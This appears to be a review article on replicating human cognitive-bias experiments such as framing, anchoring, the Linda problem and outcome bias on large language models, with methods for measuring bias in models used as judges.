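# Large Language Models as Evaluators: Replications of Human Cognitive-Bias Experiments

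## How experiments on human judgment came to be run on language models

Psychologists have long studied errors of judgment by giving people short written cases and asking for a choice or a rating. Since 2022, researchers have given the same kind of case to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whether the models, which learned from text that people wrote, absorbed human errors from it. The question is also practical, because developers now use language models to grade the output of other models, and a systematic error in the grader affects everything it grades. Two human errors are directly relevant to grading: outcome bias, which is rating a decision by how it turned out, and hindsight bias, which is overstating how foreseeable a result was once it is known.

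### Vignettes and norms

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 per cent chose A. Other respondents read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the second.

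A short written case of this kind is called a vignette. Researchers vary one detail between versions to see whether judgments change. The field that grew up around such cases is called "heuristics and biases". Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and biases are the systematic errors these shortcuts produce.

Both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so neither is the right answer, and a cautious person and a gambler can each defend a choice. It is much harder to defend a choice that changes with whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. Calling that change a bias requires a norm for how people ought to judge. Here the norm is consistency, meaning that the same facts in different words should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe the theory of decision making under risk as a model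 of an idealized decision maker that was never intended to describe real people. Biases are the ways real people's judgments depart from that model. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, likewise tie the measurement of bias to optimal models.

Some vignettes rest on a stricter norm, under which one answer is correct. In the Linda problem, respondents read about an outspoken, politically active woman and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Some psychologists criticize strict norms, partly because these norms count so much ordinary reasoning as error. The consistency norm is easier to accept, and most of the experiments on language models require only that norm.

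### One version or both

Tversky and Kahneman gave the two wordings to different groups. In this between-subjects design, each respondent sees one version, and the researcher compares group averages. In a within-subjects design, each respondent sees every version, and the researcher compares that person's answers with one another. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because differences between individuals cancel out. But someone who has read both wordings can see what changed, and may answer consistently for that reason alone.

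Both designs can be used with models. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), a software package for such experiments, can run one trial per conversation or many trials in the same conversation. A new conversation includes nothing from earlier ones, so the model has seen only one version when it responds. In a continuing conversation, the software sends the whole exchange so far with each new question, so the model also reads its earlier answers.

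Testing a model on all the items in one conversation, rather than starting a new conversation for each, can change the results considerably. Duan and colleagues had three models complete sentences about people with invented names, some ending in a vowel ("Pelcra") and some in a consonant ("Pelcrad"), and counted how often the models continued with "she" or "her". When both kinds of name appeared in one conversation, GPT-3.5 used feminine pronouns for 64 per cent of the names ending in a vowel and 34 per cent of those ending in a consonant. With a new conversation for each name, it did so for 68 and 8 per cent. The gap also widened in the other two models, Llama-2 and Vicuna. The instructions were worded somewhat differently in the two runs, so the design may not account for the whole difference, and all three models are now old.

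Researchers can also ask a model a question mid-conversation and then delete the exchange, which no psychologist can do with a person. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that allows this. The model answers with the whole earlier conversation in its context, and the framework leaves both the question and the answer out of what the model reads afterwards.

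### How a model takes part

*Language models and psychological sciences* describes how a language model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word in very large collections of text. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests with suitable responses, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text. Reasoning models have had additional training to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

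For the experiment itself, the researcher sends the vignette and a question as a prompt, usually with an instruction to reply with a number on a scale. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is, and *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a rescaling of the probabilities before sampling. Writing p for a token's original probability and T for the temperature, the rescaled probability is proportional to

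p^(1/T)

Suppose a model is asked for a rating and assigns a probability of 60 per cent to 5, 30 per cent to 6 and 10 per cent to 4. At a temperature of 1, it samples its answer with those probabilities. At 0.5 they become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at 2 they become 47, 33 and 19 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of answering 5 approaches 100 per cent.

Early studies often set the temperature to 0, which gives one answer per vignette and hides how close the runner-up was. Answers can still vary between runs at this setting. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) traces this variation in many commercial models to rounding in the graphics processors that run them. The variation is usually small. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) reports that two runs of word ratings at temperature 0 mostly correlated above .96. Researchers can instead set a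 higher temperature, run the same prompt many times and average the answers. Where a provider discloses the probabilities, they can also read them directly, which amounts to running the prompt an unlimited number of times.

A recent experiment shows how the parts fit together. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 vignettes about managerial decisions, five for each of six biases. Each had a control version and a version with one irrelevant detail altered, such as a stray number or a change from gains to losses. Seven models answered by choosing a numbered option on a scale of 7 or 11 points. Kraishan set the temperature to 1 and collected ten answers for every combination of model, vignette, version and reasoning allowance, for 12,350 calls in total. The bias score for each vignette was

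s = k × (mean for altered version − mean for control) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options on the scale and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people show. If the average on an 11-point scale moves from 5 to 7, and people would also move upwards, the score is 0.2. If people would move downwards it is −0.2. The score says nothing about which answer was right. It measures only how far an irrelevant detail moved the model.

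Ten answers from one model are draws from the same set of probabilities rather than responses from ten different people, so collecting more answers only shows more precisely how that model responds to that prompt. Kraishan therefore treats each vignette, not each answer, as an independent observation, which leaves five observations per bias despite thousands of model calls. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Machine Psychology* that slight changes of wording can change a model's output considerably, so researchers need to test many versions of a task before claiming a general pattern.

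The spread of a model's answers is also a poor guide to how much people's answers vary, because the researcher partly controls it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated nine laboratory experiments on business operations and found that raising the temperature widened the spread of the models' answers, bringing it closer to the spread of people's answers. For one experiment, the models struggled to match the published test results at the default temperature but matched them at a higher one. Readers therefore need to know the settings. The reporting checklist in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes the temperature, the number of runs, and whether the prompts were sent separately or within an ongoing chat.

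### Models as judges

In the experiments so far the model is a respondent. It can also be the examiner. An LLM judge is a language model that scores, compares or diagnoses the outputs of people or other models. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

in which x is the item under evaluation, C is the context around it (the grading instructions and any earlier conversation), P is the model that reads the two together, and E is the verdict. The verdict may be a score, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, a yes or no, a selection from several options, or a choice of the better of two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed.

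Expert graders are thorough but slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they count the words a translation or summary shares with a reference text and so miss much of the meaning. Language models came into use as judges because they can read and grade thousands of essay-length answers in an afternoon.

The most visible use of language models as judges is benchmark scoring. When test questions are too open-ended for a simple answer key, the judge's verdicts decide which model ranks higher. Developers also use judges to produce preference data. The judge marks the better of two answers to the same question, and another model trains on many such pairs. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the judge's score can itself be the reward. Errors do the most harm there because they push the next model towards whatever the judge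 overrates, while errors in benchmark scoring produce a wrong ranking.

Researchers also use language models as judges in the psychology experiments. Modern models tend to give long, varied answers that simple text matching cannot sort, and Hagendorff and colleagues note that researchers increasingly have a second model classify them. An error by the second model can then be mistaken for a finding about the first.

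### Two lines of work

The earliest work to apply research on human cognitive biases to language models aimed to predict where code-writing models would fail. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (February 2022), Jones and Steinhardt used four effects from Tversky and Kahneman's tradition, including framing and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). They altered prompts in ways that largely kept the meaning, measured the drop in accuracy, and checked the output for signs of the predicted error.

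Four months later, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested GPT-3, then among the largest models, much as a psychologist tests a volunteer. They gave it 12 vignettes at temperature 0. It answered six correctly, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make. It made the usual error on the Linda problem, for example, but solved a problem about taxi colours in which people tend to neglect the base rate, the share of each colour in the city. Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a human participant, because many of the vignettes were famous enough to have appeared in its training text and small edits made it fail. In a well-known logic puzzle with four cards, GPT-3 chose the correct two cards to turn over, but chose a wrong pair when the cards were listed in a different order.

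In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, first posted in August 2022, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated a whole sample of participants. They varied the title and surname in the prompt, so that each name, such as "Ms. Olson", represented a different person. The largest model reproduced the published findings of three classic experiments, including Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth experiment asked for rough guesses at obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With several recent models, most of the simulated participants gave the exact answer, which does not happen in human crowds.

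The field then became known as machine psychology, and its test sets grew much larger. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews the move towards large-scale evaluations that cover many biases at once. Kraishan drew his vignettes from a benchmark with 30,000 tests for 30 biases. Researchers still usually compared the models' results with human results, and *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) reviews only studies for which human baseline results exist.

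From 2023 other researchers began to measure the errors of models that grade text, to find out whether the grades could be trusted. In a typical test, they take an answer the model has already judged, change something that should not affect its quality, such as its place in the order of presentation, and ask for a new verdict, which should match the first. This research shares vocabulary with the studies that compare models with people, and *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable safety critical signals* (2026) groups *Benchmarking cognitive biases in large language models as evaluators* with those comparisons under machine psychology.

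Machine psychology experiments and tests of model judges both vary one detail and hold the rest fixed. The first compare the shift in a model's answers with the shift in people's, while the second compare a judge's verdicts before and after the change and need no human data. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who use models to make claims about people must establish that the two correspond, whereas for researchers studying the models themselves, a departure from the human pattern is as informative as a match. A model that shifts exactly as people do is therefore a good stand-in for a human participant but, for the same reason, a bad judge.

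## What counts as reproducing a human bias

A model shows a human bias if a change to a vignette that shifts people's answers also shifts the model's answers in the same direction. Testing this requires comparing people's and the model's shifts between the same two versions of the vignette. The model reproduces the bias if its answers shift in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount, and exaggerates it if they shift further in that direction. The bias is absent if the model's answers don't shift, and reversed if they shift the opposite way.

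A bias is measured by how far ratings shift between versions of a scenario, regardless of how high the ratings are. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 eight studies that psychologists had already run on people. In one version of one study, a company chairman approves a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the harm. In the other version, the programme will help the environment, and he says he doesn't care about that. Respondents rate from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise he deserves. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did. Higher ratings in both versions don't by themselves show an exaggerated bias, which would require a wider gap between the versions than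 people show.

### The evidence each result needs

Researchers estimate a model's shift from a limited number of answers, so the estimate has a margin of error. Suppose earlier studies have established that a change of wording raises people's ratings by 1 point, and researchers agree beforehand to ignore any difference below 0.3 points. The result then depends on where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's shift lies.

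| Interval for the model's shift (points) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | reproduced |
| 1.5 to 2.1 | exaggerated |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | absent |
| −1.3 to −0.7 | reversed |
| −0.4 to 1.4 | undecided |

The last interval includes zero, so a standard test would find no significant effect. But it also includes 1 point, the whole human effect. Studies with few usable answers often produce intervals this wide, which can't support a claim that the bias is absent. That claim requires an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the smallest effect of interest (here 0.3 points) before they see the data and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. An interval of 0.4 to 0.6 would fit none of the four results, because the model would lean the same way as people, but less strongly.

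Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set such thresholds in advance for experiments on recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For most measures the threshold was 5 percentage points. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction after allowing for missing answers. Only one effect was demonstrably larger than its threshold, and the estimates for the other ten fell below theirs. A significant effect can therefore be too small to matter. Jhang also notes that the tests that found no effect do not establish equivalence.

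A reproduced bias is also hard to tell from an exaggerated one. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) tested anchoring on 60 people and on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each respondent thought of a random number and then guessed how many books John, a bartender in Memphis, has at home. When the random number had to be between 10 and 20, people guessed 22.5 books on average and ChatGPT 20.8. When it had to be between 100 and 200, people guessed 80.5 and ChatGPT 106.0. The higher range thus raised the average guess by 58 books for people and by about 85 for ChatGPT.

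The experiment shows that both people and ChatGPT anchor, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT exaggerates the bias, as its larger shift suggests. The standard errors that Suri and colleagues report imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −1 to 55 books for the difference between the two shifts, so ChatGPT's shift could be the same as people's or nearly twice as large.

A model reverses a human effect only if the interval for its own effect lies entirely on the opposite side of zero. Two models did this in another study that Almeida and colleagues repeated. In the scenario, Suzy and Billy both arrive at an office at 9 a.m. and set off a motion detector. The boss has either allowed Billy to come or told him to stay away. If it takes two people to trigger the detector, human respondents agree more strongly that Billy caused the alarm when he was forbidden to come than when he was allowed.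 If one person is enough, they agree less strongly when he was forbidden. In the one-person case, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro agreed more strongly when he was forbidden, and both intervals excluded zero. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed effects in the same direction as humans, but their intervals included zero.

The human effect also has to be well established. In a study of consent, the original human respondents judged a person's consent slightly more valid when the person could have thought the decision through but didn't than when the person did think it through. Three models showed the opposite pattern. In the analysis by Almeida and colleagues, however, the human difference just missed statistical significance (p = .052), so the models may have reversed an effect that is barely present in people.

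### What Cohen's d leaves out

Studies use different scales, and psychologists usually make their results comparable with Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

M₁ and M₂ are the two means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers. By convention a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

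In a human experiment, s mostly reflects how much people disagree with one another. In an experiment on a model, it reflects how much the answers vary when the researcher sends the same prompt again, which is often very little. In the harm version of the chairman study, the standard deviation of blame ratings was 1.32 for people and averaged 0.30 across the four models. If a change of wording moved the average rating by one point in both people and a model with these standard deviations, d would be 1 / 1.32 = 0.76 for people and 1 / 0.30 = 3.33 for the model, more than four times as large for the same shift.

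A large d is therefore not enough to show that a model exaggerates a bias. In the chairman study, Claude 2.1's ratings of blame and praise differed less between the two versions than people's did. Yet Almeida and colleagues report d values from 1.58 to 11.06 for the four models, so even Claude 2.1's was at least about twice the conventional threshold for a large effect.

If a model gives the same answer in every run of each version of a question, d is undefined, because it is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, which is zero. Suri and colleagues asked for a rating, from 1 to 7, of a medicine described in one version as having helped 70 of 100 patients and in the other as having failed to help 30 of 100. ChatGPT answered 5 in all 11 runs of the first version and 4 in all 11 runs of the second. People's averages were 5.2 and 4.6, a d of about 0.85. The effects can still be compared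 in rating points, where the difference was 1 for ChatGPT and 0.6 for people.

Researchers should therefore report the raw difference and both standard deviations alongside d. They can also divide both shifts by the human standard deviation, which puts people and the model on the same scale. In the one-point example above, both effect sizes would then be 0.76.

Raw differences are less informative for yes-or-no questions. In Joshua Knobe's original chairman study, 82 per cent of people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. For GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, the figures were 100 and 0 per cent. The gap is wider in the models, at 100 points against 59, but this may show only that people disagree with one another while a model gives the same answer each time, rather than that the models exaggerate the bias. One person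 who held the majority view and answered the question a hundred times would also produce 100 and 0.

Some researchers construct their own bias scores, and these can distort the comparison too. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built the benchmark from which Kraishan took vignettes. They mostly score a pair of answers as

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

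where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions and k is +1 or −1. Because the larger answer is the divisor, the same step counts for more at the low end of the scale. On a 7-point scale, a move between 1 and 2 scores 0.5 and a move between 6 and 7 scores 0.14. Kraishan's score, which divides by the length of the scale, gives 0.17 for both. A model that rates everything low can look more biased on the first measure without being any easier to move.

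### A hundred answers are not a hundred people

Almeida and colleagues generated 100 answers per model for most of their studies, which would be a respectable sample size in psychology. They treat the spread of a model's answers like the spread of opinion in a population, but the analogy fails for statistical significance.

The margin of error on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the margin is about 0.06 points for 100 answers and 0.006 for 10,000. At that precision, nearly any change of wording will produce a statistically significant difference, and collecting more answers takes only computing time. As with Kraishan's ten answers per prompt, the precision applies only to one model and one prompt.

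Jhang, like Kraishan, therefore counts vignettes rather than answers, and resamples whole items when calculating the margin of error. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) has an extreme form of the same problem. It measures the probability that a model assigns to each of 101 possible answers, from 0 to 100 per cent, and compares these probabilities under a high and a low anchor. All of them come from the same two prompts. Valencia-Clavijo runs the usual significance tests but warns that the values are not independent observations, so the results describe only those prompts.

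Sometimes a model's answers vary too little to test whether it reproduces a human result. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had re-run well-known psychology experiments on people. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer in all or almost all runs, even on political orientation, economic preferences and moral philosophy, where people differ widely, so the researchers could not run their planned tests. They call this lack of variation the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if each had one right answer. Of the other eight studies, three replicated the original result.

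Those six studies do not belong under "absent". If a model chooses the same option whatever the wording, the wording may have no effect on it, or its preference for that option may be too strong for an ordinary change in wording to alter its choice. A harder question or a finer scale might distinguish the two cases.

The fixed answer can also depend on the order of the options, so it does not show that the model has a settled opinion. Park and colleagues found that one "correct answer" stayed the same when the demographic details in the prompt changed, and that most, but not all, stayed the same when the order of the options changed. The model's self-reported political orientation changed from conservative to liberal when the order was reversed.

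Later models also show the effect, but unevenly. In Almeida and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 always placed themselves in the political centre, regardless of the scale's direction. But when asked whether someone had broken a rule, the models gave answers that varied nearly as much as people's, with an average standard deviation of 1.36 against 1.58. In the consent study, GPT-4's answers varied more than people's. The variation also depends on the temperature setting, which Almeida and colleagues raised to 1.2 for GPT-4 because its answers varied so little at the default of 1.

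### Whether the model has seen the problem before

The best-known vignettes appear in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of web pages, usually with an explanation of the error. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text contains a test item or discussion of it. Contamination can make a model look less biased or more biased than it is. A model may answer the famous problem correctly because it has learned the textbook explanation, yet still make the error elsewhere. It may also repeat the common human answer because it has learned what most people choose, without being prone to the bias in general.

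Suri and colleagues had planned to use the Linda problem, and in their first trials ChatGPT consistently made the usual human error. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on human feedback in the meantime. They had no way to check, and one overnight change is weak evidence for that explanation, but it persuaded them to avoid the Linda problem and the disease problem and write their own.

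Suri and colleagues replaced the Linda problem with a new one, in which a long-haired woman in a colourful coat sits reading in a café. They asked whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The second answer can't be more likely, since every artist who likes to read is an artist, but ChatGPT chose it in 18 of 20 runs. Nobody had published human results for this problem, so the researchers collected their own, and 10 of 20 people chose the second answer.

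The human participants split 10 to 10, as they might have by guessing, but their reasons suggest that they weren't guessing. All ten who chose "artist" explained that the combination had to be less likely, while the ten who chose the combination said that it suited the woman's clothes and behaviour. ChatGPT gave the second kind of reason, and in the one run in which it chose "artist" it did not mention that the combination had to be less likely. In 20 runs of one prompt, GPT-3.5 made the error more often than people did, on a problem it could not have memorized.

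Other researchers keep the famous problem but analyze it separately. In the classic anchoring experiment, a wheel of fortune stops at 10 or 65, and people then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo gave this question to six small, open models as a check on the method, but left it out of the totals because the models had probably seen it. The totals come from five new questions, such as the percentage of Asian countries, and new pairs of numbers that are also 55 apart. The models still mostly shifted towards the higher number, so they were probably not just repeating remembered figures, although the new questions are similar enough to the original that a model could recognize the type.

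The median shift across the six models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment. Valencia-Clavijo does not conclude that the models anchor less than people, since the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from several others. New items solve the contamination problem, but they have no human results for comparison unless researchers also test people on them, as Suri and colleagues did.

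New items also grow old. Once a paper prints its vignettes, later models may train on them.

A more direct test is to change the recognizable words in a problem and leave its logic alone. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, say that a model has token bias if such changes move its answers in a predictable direction. They generated new problems of the Linda type and gave a model each problem in two forms, original and altered. Pairs in which both answers are right, or both wrong, say nothing about the change. The test uses the remaining pairs:

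z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

Here a is the number of pairs in which the model solves only the original, and b is the number in which it solves only the altered form. If the change doesn't affect the model, a and b should be about equal. If a were 30 and b were 10, z would be −3.2. Chance alone would put z outside ±1.96 only about one time in twenty.

The experiment most relevant to memory gave the model a solved example and then a new problem. The example was either the Linda problem itself or the same problem about a man named Bob. A model that understood the example should learn as much from either version. In one case Jiang and colleagues report, GPT-4 solved the new problem after reading about Linda but failed it after reading about Bob. They conclude from their experiments that most models rely heavily on surface patterns, and that much of the models' success on classic problems comes from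 recognizing them. If so, models are more biased than their results on those problems suggest.

Some of Jiang and colleagues' changes do not test recognition. In another experiment, they replaced the fitting detail in the answer with an irrelevant one. The problem describes Kai as a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage. In the original answer he is a law enforcement worker who joins cultural preservation organizations, and in the altered answer he is a law enforcement worker who learns the ukulele. Jiang and colleagues predict that a model without genuine reasoning will do better on the altered version. People would probably do better too, since the extra detail in the Linda problem misleads them by suiting the description so well. A model that improves in this experiment is behaving as people do, and may never have seen a similar problem.

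The same objection applies to masking. In *Meaningless is better*, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) took the café problem from Suri and colleagues and replaced the suggestive words with meaningless codes. The colourful coat became "a214s" and the artist became "b321". One masked version included neutral descriptions of the codes, such as "a type of occupation", and another did not. A control prompt kept the original words and added the descriptions, to check whether the descriptions alone could explain any change. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (through Microsoft's Copilot), Gemini and Llama 2, running the original prompt 20 times on each model and each altered prompt 10 times, each time in a new conversation. Masking significantly reduced the conjunction error, the mistake people make in the Linda problem.

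This is good evidence that the words trigger the error. It is much weaker evidence about memory, because masking removes the story along with anything the model might recognize. The choice is then between "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i", which makes the logic plain. Chadimová and colleagues also chose which words to mask partly by looking at the models' wrong answers to this same problem, so the method may work less well on a new one. For Copilot, they dropped the opening instruction, "pretend to be an agent who can do anything", from the masked and control prompts but not from the original, which changed two things at once.

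Swapping a name can separate memory from bias because it removes what is familiar but keeps the story, whereas masking cannot because it removes the story too. Results so far suggest that recall explains some correct answers to famous problems. Recall is a poor explanation for errors on problems that researchers have just written, like the café problem in 2023.

### Lost answers, assumed roles and mixed cues

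Models sometimes refuse to answer, write an essay or choose a number off the scale, and researchers usually discard such replies. In a questionnaire on moral values, Almeida and colleagues could use all 100 of GPT-4's replies but only 47 of Gemini Pro's, 25 of Claude 2.1's and 23 of Llama 2's. In a study of deception, Llama 2 gave no usable answers.

Discarding answers leaves less data, which makes a real effect easier to miss. In an experiment on hindsight, only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 replies were usable, and four of its six measures showed no significant effect. With two groups of 14, a test would miss an effect of d = 0.83, the largest in the human version, more than 40% of the time. Discarding answers can also bias the remaining data, because models are more likely to refuse some questions than others. If a model refuses mainly when the vignette ends badly, the two groups of remaining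 answers are no longer comparable.

Jhang guards against this by recalculating each result with the missing answers set to 0 or 100 per cent, whichever would weaken the result most. In one comparison on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 89 of 90 items with complete data showed a significant effect of 1.6 percentage points. When the last item was filled in this way and included, the estimate fell to 1.1 points and the interval included zero.

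Random answers also hide an effect, even when they are usable. The smallest model Malberg and colleagues tested, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, had surprisingly low bias scores, but it also failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. A program that picks options at random scores close to zero on average, so a low score may only mean that the model was not following the question.

The role that the prompt assigns to the model also affects what the answer means. Almeida and colleagues told their models that they were an artificial intelligence responding to psychological scales. Suri and colleagues asked people to imagine being a doctor and rating the medicine. ChatGPT answered that it was an AI and could not imagine this, so they asked it how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine, which is a different question. If doctors do rate medicines lower when they read about failures,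 a model may correctly predict those lower ratings without judging the medicine to be worse itself. The problem is greatest for a digital twin, a model that is given one real person's survey answers and told to respond as that person, because it is supposed to have that person's biases.

Two groups of researchers reached opposite results when they tested language models for status-quo bias, the preference for whatever option is already in place. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) gave models the role of economic agents with their own preferences and information, and repeated experiments that included a 1988 study of the bias by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. The models preferred the status quo, a result qualitatively similar to the original. Malberg and colleagues had 20 models make decisions as managers in various industries, at temperature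 0. On average, these models strongly preferred change.

Jhang points out that earlier prompts often combined three cues by labelling one option as the current one, filling it in as the default, and implying that somebody had endorsed it. The first two are irrelevant, but the third is not, since it is sensible to lean towards an option that is in place because a competent person chose it.

To separate these cues, Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions and asked models for the probability that one of the two options was better for the person deciding. Some prompts called one option the status quo and explained that it had been picked by chance. Others said that a random process had filled in one option as the default, or that an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances had recommended it. Switching was free. Jhang measured each cue's effect as the probability a model gave an option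 when that option had the cue, minus the probability when the other option had it. Advice shifted every model's probability by more than 5 percentage points. None of the planned tests confirmed an effect of the status-quo label or the default.

This makes implied endorsement a plausible source of the preference that Horton and colleagues found, but Jhang asked which option was better for somebody else, while the simulated agents and managers chose for themselves. Endorsement also doesn't explain why the models in the benchmark preferred change. They may have done so because a prompt about a manager facing a decision implies that the manager should do something, but nobody has tested this. So far, status-quo bias is reproduced under the prompts of Horton and colleagues and reversed under those of Malberg and colleagues, while the result under Jhang's is undecided.

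## Outcome bias: judging a decision by its result

Rating a decision by its result is outcome bias only when the result adds no relevant information about what the decider knew. Psychologists test for it by describing the same decision with two different results and comparing the ratings. Participants judge how good the decision was, whereas in studies of hindsight bias, including those on blame in negligence cases, they judge how foreseeable the result was.

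### The heart operation

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments in 1988. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) describes the first of them and repeats part of it. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical cases and asked them to rate each decision and explain the rating. Ratings ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In the case that later researchers have reused, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds in one version of the case and fails in the other.

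The students rated decisions higher when the outcome was good, even though they said outcomes should not affect their judgment. From the published statistics, Aiyer and colleagues calculate an effect of d = 0.53 when the physician made the decision and 0.21 when the patient did. With so few students, both figures are very uncertain, and the interval for the patient's decision includes zero. Each student saw both endings, and some reported giving the second version the same rating because they remembered the first. This would have made the effect look smaller.

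For the replication, Aiyer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, recruited participants online and kept 692 after exclusions. Each participant read one version of the case, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. The risk of death was 8 per cent in all four versions. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions about the case correctly, including one about the risk of death.

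| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Both effects are larger than in the original, though Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing effect sizes from the two designs. The average rating stayed above zero even after a failure, so people on the whole still thought the operation was the right choice. But they disagreed much more after a failure. The standard deviation of ratings for the physician's decision was 1.55, compared with 0.84 after a success. Every version included an ending, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

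A failed operation lowered participants' judgments of the decision more when the physician had made it than when the patient had. In their written reasons after a failure, 29 of 175 people mentioned ethical concerns about the physician's decision, and none of 177 did so about the patient's. This suggests that some participants may have objected to a doctor choosing this risk for somebody else, and a death may have brought that objection to mind.

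Aiyer and colleagues also asked how responsible the decider was, whether most people would have made the same choice, and whether the outcome should count. Participants held deciders more responsible for successes (6.01 on a 7-point scale) than for failures (5.51), which surprised the researchers. Participants also rated the choice as more typical after a success (4.04 on a 5-point scale) than after a failure (3.78). In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about what others would do accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the outcome bias.

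The answers to the last question make it less clear that the effect is a bias. Most participants thought that the outcome should count, with average ratings above 4 out of 5. Only 44 said that it probably or definitely should not, and they broke their own rule, rating the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64, interval 0.21 to 1.08). The others may have been applying a rule that Baron and Hershey would reject. Whether that is an error depends on what an outcome can reveal about a decision.

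### When an outcome is evidence

Outcomes are often good evidence. Suppose a hospital reviews a decision to operate, knowing only that the patient died. The reviewer doesn't know which tests the surgeon ordered or what they showed. From the surgeon's record, the reviewer thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the decision was good, meaning sound given what the surgeon knew. Patients die in 5 per cent of operations that follow a good decision and in 20 per cent of those that follow a bad one, because bad decisions include operating on people who are too frail. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this decision was good:

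P(good | death) = (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37

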